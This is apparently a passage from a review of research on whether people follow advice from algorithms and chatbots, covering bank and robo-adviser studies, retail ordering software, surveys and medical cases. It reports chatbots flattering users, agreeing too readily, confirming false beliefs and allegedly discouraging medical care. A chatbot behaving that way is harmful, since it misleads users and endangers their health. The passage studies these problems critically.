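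In the simulation, the advice also depended on how people asked. Men and women received different recommendations about how much to invest in shares. About two-thirds of the difference came from differences in their requests, and the rest from how the model responded when told the person's gender. As with the medical chatbots, the quality of the advice depends partly on what the user types. A simulation can capture that, but it has to assume that people follow the advice for decades, while the longest of these trials lasted only months.

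## Field experiments and records from systems in use

Researchers can also study advice in systems people already use, such as a savings plan, a shop's ordering software or a chatbot. The users often have their own money or pay at stake. A saver who ignores a real recommendation bears the financial consequences, unlike Choi and colleagues' participants, who divided an imaginary pension balance. Users also get advice repeatedly, and the system records what they do, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories.

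The main weakness of these records is that people choose when to override the advice. Suppose a budgeting app recommends saving £200 a month, and a woman does so except when something goes wrong, such as her car breaking down. Her bank balance will be lower after the months when she overrode the app, but the breakdown caused both the override and the low balance. Following the app might have left her unable to get to work. Comparing a person only with herself removes the differences between people who follow advice and people who don't, but the situations in which she overrides advice still differ from those in which she follows it.

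### Loan advice at a savings bank

Assigning the advice at random avoids part of this problem. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this at a large German savings bank, which was considering offering investments in personal loans. In autumn 2021, the researchers approached customers in two branches and showed each the same ten loans from a lending platform. The loans were old, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. For each loan, customers got €100 to invest or keep. They made their decisions, saw advice and decided again. At least one in ten customers would be paid the actual result of one decision, picked at random.

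The AI was a neural network trained on more than a million past loans. For the bankers' advice, 27 of the bank's staff judged some of the loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and then made final recommendations. The advice for each loan was the most common recommendation. Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 were told that their advice came from the AI and 42 that it came from a banker who had worked with the AI. The other 43 also saw the bankers' advice but were not told that AI had played a part.

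On four of the loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical advice. Customers' final decisions matched that advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when it came from a banker with AI. Over all ten loans, Yang and colleagues estimate a difference of 15.5 percentage points, most of it on the riskier loans.

These percentages include decisions that already matched the advice before customers saw it, so they don't show how much customers relied on it. On those four loans, 69% of first decisions in the AI group already matched the advice, compared with 66% in the group with a banker and AI. The banker's advice then raised agreement by about 14 points, while the AI's advice had no net effect. This could partly be chance, because there were only 180 decisions in the AI group. Across all the loans and all three groups, the share of decisions that matched the advice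 rose from 52% to 67% after customers saw it, so they were not ignoring advice in general.

The banker's effect doesn't seem to come from combining a person with an AI, because customers followed the banker's advice about equally often whether or not they knew about the AI. But the bank had assured everyone with a banker that the banker's commission gave no incentive to mislead them. The AI group was told how well the AI had done in tests but got no such assurance. Some of the difference may therefore come from beliefs about goodwill, which the bank could have encouraged for the AI too.

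Yang and colleagues removed most of these differences in an online experiment with 87 people, all of whom learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. The banker's advantage was about 7 points. Participants had expected a banker with AI to be right more often than AI alone (76% compared with 69%), but adjusting for these expectations barely changed the result. People who felt more comfortable and content relying on their adviser followed it more, but as in several earlier experiments, they gave these ratings only after making their decisions.

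### What the customers earned

Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were 45% higher with the banker and AI than with the AI alone. The figure comes from an analysis of the logarithm of each payoff plus €1, so it doesn't mean that customers got 45% more money. A customer who invested in a loan that defaulted got nothing, one who didn't invest kept €100, and one who invested in the best loan got €231. On this scale, the difference between nothing and €100 is 4.6, while the difference between €100 and €231 is only 0.8. The 45% therefore mostly reflects how often customers avoided losing everything.

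After customers received advice, their average payoff per loan across the three groups fell slightly, from €115.15 for their first decisions to €110.82 for their final ones. This could happen because following the advice paid less than customers' own first choices. Based on the published details of the ten loans, someone who followed every recommendation would have averaged about €107 with the AI and €111 with the banker. Both advisers were right about seven of the ten loans, but both recommended against the one that paid €231.

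Ten loans are too few to show that the advice was bad, and it might have helped on ten others. The comparison between groups is also more favorable to the banker. On the four loans where the advice was identical, it happened to be right every time, so customers who followed it more closely made better decisions. But Yang and colleagues warn that a reassuring banker could also make people follow bad advice more closely.

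### Robo-advisers that recommend and robo-advisers that trade

The bank's customers met their adviser once, but a robo-adviser, an online service that recommends or manages investments, can advise the same person for years. Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied one that only makes recommendations. The asset manager Amundi, where Brière works, introduced it to employee savings plans in September 2017. Savers answered questions about their knowledge, time horizon and attitude to risk, and the service proposed a portfolio. If they accepted, it put the portfolio in place and later emailed them whenever their investments drifted too far from the target, though they were free to ignore these emails.

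Of the 1.2 million employees who came across the service, 14,635 signed up. Bianchi and Brière compared them with people who had answered the service's questions but not signed up. Those who signed up logged in more, traded more and held about 3 percentage points more of their savings in shares, compared with an average of 22%. Their returns were about 2 percentage points higher.

The comparison group had shown interest in the service, which makes it a better comparison than people who never looked. But users still differed in some way from those who stopped before signing up, and part of their higher return probably came from holding more shares. To separate the effect of later adjustments, Bianchi and Brière picked out 1,295 people who had turned the service down but already held a similar mix of investments to its users. Users still earned about 1 percentage point more than this group,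 which they attribute to rebalancing, or moving money back towards the target mix.

Other robo-advisers trade on the client's behalf, so once clients have chosen the service, they have no recommendations to follow or ignore. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) studied people who had managed their own investments before joining a large American service of this kind. The service increased their holdings of index funds, lowered their fees and improved their returns relative to the risk they took. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, identifies the service as Vanguard's. Its clients also have some contact with human advisers.

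Clients choose these services for themselves, so it is hard to separate the effects of access from those of motivation, but a sudden change in who can sign up can help. In July 2015, another American robo-adviser unexpectedly cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. Households with modest savings gained access because of the company's decision rather than any change in their own motivation, so economists could use the cut to study the value of access.

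The two kinds of service had different clients, funds and fees, and Vanguard's included human advisers, so the difference in their gains isn't a good measure of the value of delegation. Bianchi and Brière made a closer comparison by calculating what the investors they studied would have earned if the robot had rebalanced automatically at each alert. Leaving the choice to investors cost them only about 0.05 percentage points a year, or €17 for someone with the average €34,000.

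An alert raised rebalancing by only about 0.29 trades a month, so many investors must have done nothing in response. When investors did rebalance, they typically followed the robot's advice, according to TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025). People can ignore most alerts without much harm if their current portfolio is nearly as good as the target.

Investors differed widely around this average. They were less likely to rebalance when markets were falling, and young people, women and people with small portfolios were less likely to respond. The calculation also assumes that the same people would have stayed with an automatic service. Some might have cancelled it in a falling market, or never signed up for a robot that could trade without their approval. So even this comparison shows only what automatic trades would have added for people who had already accepted a robot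 that left them in control.

### Overriding an algorithm at work

Employers can often see what an algorithm recommended, what the employee did and what happened to sales. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested an algorithm that recommended which drinks to stock in Japanese vending machines. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), it raised revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment, because workers on average didn't follow it. The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but HKUST (2022) reports that the main reason they gave for not following the advice was the extra work.

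Workers didn't follow the algorithm, so the failure to raise revenue isn't evidence against it. It isn't evidence of distrust either, since a worker may believe a recommendation and still not want to empty and refill a machine. Workers were more willing to follow the algorithm when it took their own forecasts into account, perhaps because they thought the advice was better or because they liked having a say.

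Supermarket managers have sometimes had good reason to override ordering software. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 product-store combinations at a chain whose software recommended what to reorder. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. Shelf space and the size of a product's delivery cases helped predict which orders they moved, so their decisions were at least partly practical. The researchers conclude that managers improved on the software by considering things it left out. For example, a manager might know that nobody has time to unpack a large delivery on a Saturday.

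Local experience can also mislead managers. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who delayed orders the software had recommended and rushed to place others it had not. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* gives censorship bias as one possible reason for bad overrides. If a shop has ten loaves and sells all ten, the manager sees ten sales but not the five customers who left without bread. A manager who treats ten as the true demand will order too few and run out again.

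Two experiments on spare parts measured how overrides affected profits, rather than comparing the orders that people changed with the ones they left alone. At a car parts retailer, merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for products with growing sales but reduced it for mature and declining ones. The merchants' knowledge may have been more valuable for growing products because an algorithm has less history to learn from when a product is new.

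In the later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the sales forecasts that the algorithm used. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. The experiments differed in other ways, but perhaps people do better when they give an algorithm information it lacks than when they change its answer. The woman with the broken-down car could tell her budgeting app about the repair bill and ask for a new plan instead of ignoring the £200. But professional merchants make such adjustments all the time, and she may be worse at judging which facts matter.

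### What people ask chatbots to decide

Companies that run chatbots have records of far more decisions, but the records mostly don't show how those decisions turned out. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026, and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier picked out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, leaving out general requests for facts or opinions. About 6% of the conversations qualified. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

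The chatbot's advice also responded to the user. Claude agreed too readily or praised too much in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. When people pushed back, the rate across all topics was 18%, twice as high as when they didn't. Most of the experiments described earlier tested whether people moved towards a fixed recommendation. In a real conversation, the chatbot may change its advice to suit the user, who then follows a recommendation that is largely her own opinion.

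In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were letting Claude distort their beliefs or take over their judgement. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk.

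| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Handing over moral judgement | User regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | User systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Handing over decisions and actions | User regularly delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

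Severe risk of distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations on personal topics. At least one occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those on health, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

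These ratings describe what could go wrong. If a man asks Claude to write every message to his girlfriend, he counts as handing over his actions even if the messages say exactly what he means. So for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, the researchers also looked for signs that something had gone wrong, such as a user regretting an action or acting on a false belief.

About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs of regrettable actions. Users had typically sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached them on. Some then told Claude things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most did not express regret and apparently still held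 the belief.

### How far to trust these rates

Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. That is a fairly easy test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. False alarms can also distort estimates of rare events. If the classifier wrongly found signs of regret in one conversation in 5,000, that would be 0.02%, more than the whole reported rate. The researchers reduced this risk by looking for such signs only in conversations already rated moderate or severe, but they caution against treating their rates as precise.

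The researchers think the true rates of harm are probably higher, because they examined each conversation by itself. Suppose a woman sends a message that Claude wrote for her on Monday, then tells Claude in a new conversation on Friday that it ruined a friendship. The researchers could not connect the two conversations. They would also miss the harm if she complained only to her sister or never realised that the message had done any damage.

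The 0.018% is a share of all conversations, so it doesn't show how often people who followed Claude's advice regretted it. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many people followed the advice. If people did so after 1% of all conversations, the rate would be 1.8%, and if they did so after 10%, it would be 0.18%. Regret also doesn't prove that the advice did harm, since someone who regrets sending a message Claude suggested might have regretted the angrier one they were about to send even more.

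Users' ratings aren't a reliable sign of these risks. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but those with signs of regrettable actions got a smaller share. People may like a conversation that misleads them because they haven't noticed that it did. The risks became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

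Some users in these records showed something like trust in Claude, treating it as an authority with phrases such as "you know better than me". Signs of actual harm were more common among them. But the same AI model rated both the deference and the harm from the same text, so a single dramatic sentence could raise both ratings. People in a crisis may also be more deferential and more likely to do something they regret, whatever Claude tells them.

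Following the same person across conversations would help. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) does this with participants' own chat histories, and finds that in most exchanges they treated ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) includes labels for whether people wanted help with a personal decision and whether ChatGPT suggested seeing a health professional. But even a complete history would show only that a chatbot told the woman with the headache to see a doctor, not whether she went, unless she came back and mentioned it. Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they get guidance from Claude to find out what they did.

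## Surveys and reports of individual cases

Company records usually end when the user closes the chat, but researchers can use surveys to ask people what they did next and how much they trusted the advice. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. Of the adults surveyed, 49% used AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024. One in five used them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice.

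The wording of a question can change such figures a lot. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether they used chatbots for any of eight health reasons, such as understanding lab results. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% did. Overall chatbot use had risen only from 49% to 51% (Pew Research Center, 2026), so most of the difference between 20% and 34% probably comes from the questions. A man who pastes his blood test into a chatbot may not consider this medical advice, but he will say yes if a survey mentions lab results.

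Other surveys asked about different periods and kinds of advice. The American health research organisation KFF (2026) asked about the past year. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a survey by the polling company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) covers advice on personal problems in Britain.

| Survey | People and date | What they said they did | Share |
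|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots "to get medical advice" | 20% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Use chatbots "to help decide whether to go to a doctor" | 15% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Asked AI about their physical health in the past year | 29% |
| Raynes and Maese | Over 5,500 US adults, October–December 2025 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
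| Ipsos | 2,189 British adults aged 16–75, July 2025 | Have used AI for "advice about personal problems / issues" | 18% |

Fewer people seem to ask AI about money. In the FCA's *AI consumer research*, a survey of 5,026 people by the UK's financial regulator, 16% used AI for a personal finance task, mainly to summarise information or get suggestions.

### Trust among users and non-users

KFF also asked people how far they trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. Of the 29% of US adults who had asked AI about their physical health, 69% trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount", compared with 18% of those who hadn't asked. Roughly 20% of all US adults had therefore asked AI and trusted it, while another 13% trusted it without having asked.

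| | Asked AI in the past year | Did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI on health | 20% | 13% |
| Do not trust it, or gave no view | 9% | 58% |

About 61% of the people who trusted AI had asked it (20 out of 33), compared with 13% of the people who didn't (9 out of 67). Most of the laboratory experiments found a much weaker relationship between trust and following advice. Trust may affect whether people ask AI more than it affects what they do with the answer.

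But the survey can't show that trust made people ask. Some may have tried a chatbot out of curiosity and come to trust it because the answers seemed good. Others may have stopped asking after a bad answer, and would now count as people who neither ask nor trust. Three in ten users asked without saying they trusted AI, perhaps because asking is free and they could check the answer elsewhere.

Gallup's survey appears to show much less trust. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, a third trusted the information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy. The answer options may explain most of the gap between the two surveys. If everyone in Gallup's neutral third had said they trusted AI "a fair amount", the total share expressing trust would be 66%, close to KFF's 69%.

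People can also value advice they don't consider very accurate. In an October 2025 Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% of users rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient. In Pew's June survey, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful. Someone might find a chatbot's list of questions for her doctor helpful without believing everything else it told her. None of these survey questions covers goodwill.

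British surveys show a similar divide between users and everyone else. YouGov's *What do Britons think AI chatbots are good at?* found that only 12% of the public thought AI could give good relationship advice. Yet in Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends* survey, 26% of people who had used generative AI had asked it about personal problems, and 42% of those who had asked believed its information was always factually accurate. The two results are compatible because only 63% of UK adults had used generative AI, so this last group would make up about 7% of all adults (0.63 × 0.26 × 0.42).

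A negative view of AI doesn't stop people from using it. Americans under 30 are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society, but 44% of those under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of people aged 65 or over. Attitudes still seem to matter, since 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used it for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned.

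### Skipping a visit to the doctor

In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. The physical health users who did not follow up may have had reasons unrelated to the AI. Some probably had a symptom that went away, or only wanted to understand a test result they had already discussed with a doctor.

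In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent users said that, because of information they got from AI, they did not see a healthcare provider they otherwise would have seen.

Raynes and Maese estimate that this 14% represents 14 million adults, which doesn't match their other figures. A quarter of US adults is about 66 million people, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The 2,407 people who answered the question make up over 40% of the sample, so the larger estimate may use a broader definition of a user. The survey doesn't show how many of these people needed to see anyone. In the same survey, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and some of them may have been referring to the same cancelled visit.

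People can underestimate an AI's influence on them, as in the experiment on moral advice, so the true figure could be higher than 14%. It could also be lower, because some people may credit the AI with a decision they would have made anyway. For example, the woman with the headache might say that a reassuring reply kept her at home, even if she had already been looking for a reason to avoid going to the surgery. In another poll, KFF found that most AI users were confident they could tell true information from false, but the experiments with deliberately wrong advice give little support for that confidence.

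Comparing users with non-users wouldn't settle whether the advice affects health either. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, so users might be healthier for reasons unrelated to the advice. But some people ask a chatbot because they can't get other help, and if they end up in worse health, the cause may be the lack of a doctor's care rather than the chatbot. Among recent users surveyed by Gallup, 32% of those with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

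### The man who replaced his salt

A case report can follow one person in much more detail than a survey can. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no history of psychiatric illness who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him.

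The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. In the early twentieth century, many medicines for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide, and bromide poisoning may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still stable two weeks after he left.

As he improved, he told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) but could find advice only on cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment by removing chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide could replace chloride. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

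The blood tests leave little doubt that he was poisoned, but nobody knows what answer ChatGPT gave him. The doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think the answer was probably about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

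The man may not have told ChatGPT that he planned to eat the substitute. ChatGPT may have warned him, and he may have looked for confirmation elsewhere. His account is also uncertain, because he gave it while recovering from psychosis and had at first told the doctors he took no supplements.

If the man asked about food and ChatGPT recommended bromide, he followed dangerous advice. But if he asked a chemistry question and got a correct answer, the decision to eat bromide was his own. In either case, the plan to give up chloride came from him, and a search engine might have led him to the same product. His actions also don't show how much he trusted ChatGPT, since he may have mainly trusted his own knowledge of nutrition.

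In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so a current chatbot might answer the same question very differently.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports his claim that he spent months asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about worsening symptoms, and that it talked him out of seeking care. According to the complaint, it told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous", urged him to stay "recliner-bound" and described staying at home as "a form of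 worship".

On 13 July 2025, hours after one of these exchanges, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. Doctors found clots in both lungs and said that his immobility had probably made things worse. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from his lawyers, claims that the chatbot's authoritative and flattering tone made him rely on it more.

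OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. It added that explaining people's medical decisions by chatbots alone is an oversimplification.

OpenAI's reply is mostly about how people should use ChatGPT, but the chatbot's effect on Winters depends on how he actually used it. The quoted messages make this case easier to assess than the bromide case. But his lawyers chose which ones to quote, and the full record could also include advice to see a doctor. Even if it doesn't, the messages can't show whether he would have gone to hospital without ChatGPT, or how much treating him earlier would have helped. As OpenAI says, other things influence such decisions, but the chatbot may still have influenced this one.

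In a lawsuit from October 2026, the idea of going against medical advice may have come partly from the user. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy accuse ChatGPT of designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, names her as Bowen Wan, who died of a seizure at 31. Wan reportedly asked whether she could cut up pills of a different drug, an antidepressant, without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT said she could. An adviser who only agrees with a plan can still affect the outcome if the person would otherwise have reconsidered.

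### Why cases don't give a rate

Helpful advice is less likely than harmful advice to become a documented case. If a woman gets to hospital in time because she followed a chatbot's advice, she has no reason to sue, and her doctors have little reason to write about her in a journal. Surveys do record people who believe that AI helped them. In Gallup's survey, whose answers were not checked against medical records, 22% of people who had used AI for health said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 46% said it had made them more confident when talking to a provider. Among recent users, 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

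A rate also depends on how many people received advice. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. If the answers seriously harmed one in a million of these daily users, there would be 40 victims a day, or more than 14,000 a year. Newspapers could then report a new case every day even though each user's risk on a given day was tiny.

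The number of published cases doesn't show how many victims there are, because a case is published only if someone connects the harm with the chatbot and makes it public. Twenty published cases could come from a total of 25 or of 20,000.

Even a complete count of bad outcomes wouldn't show whether chatbots did more harm than good. Suppose that 30,000 users a year ask about the early symptoms of a dangerous illness, the chatbot tells 90% of them to see a doctor and the rest to wait, and everyone follows its advice. That would produce 3,000 transcripts of a chatbot telling someone with a dangerous illness to wait. Those transcripts could be identical whether the chatbot reduced or increased the number of people who delayed. If 6,000 users would have stayed at home without the chatbot, it halved that number, but if only 1,000 would have, it tripled it.
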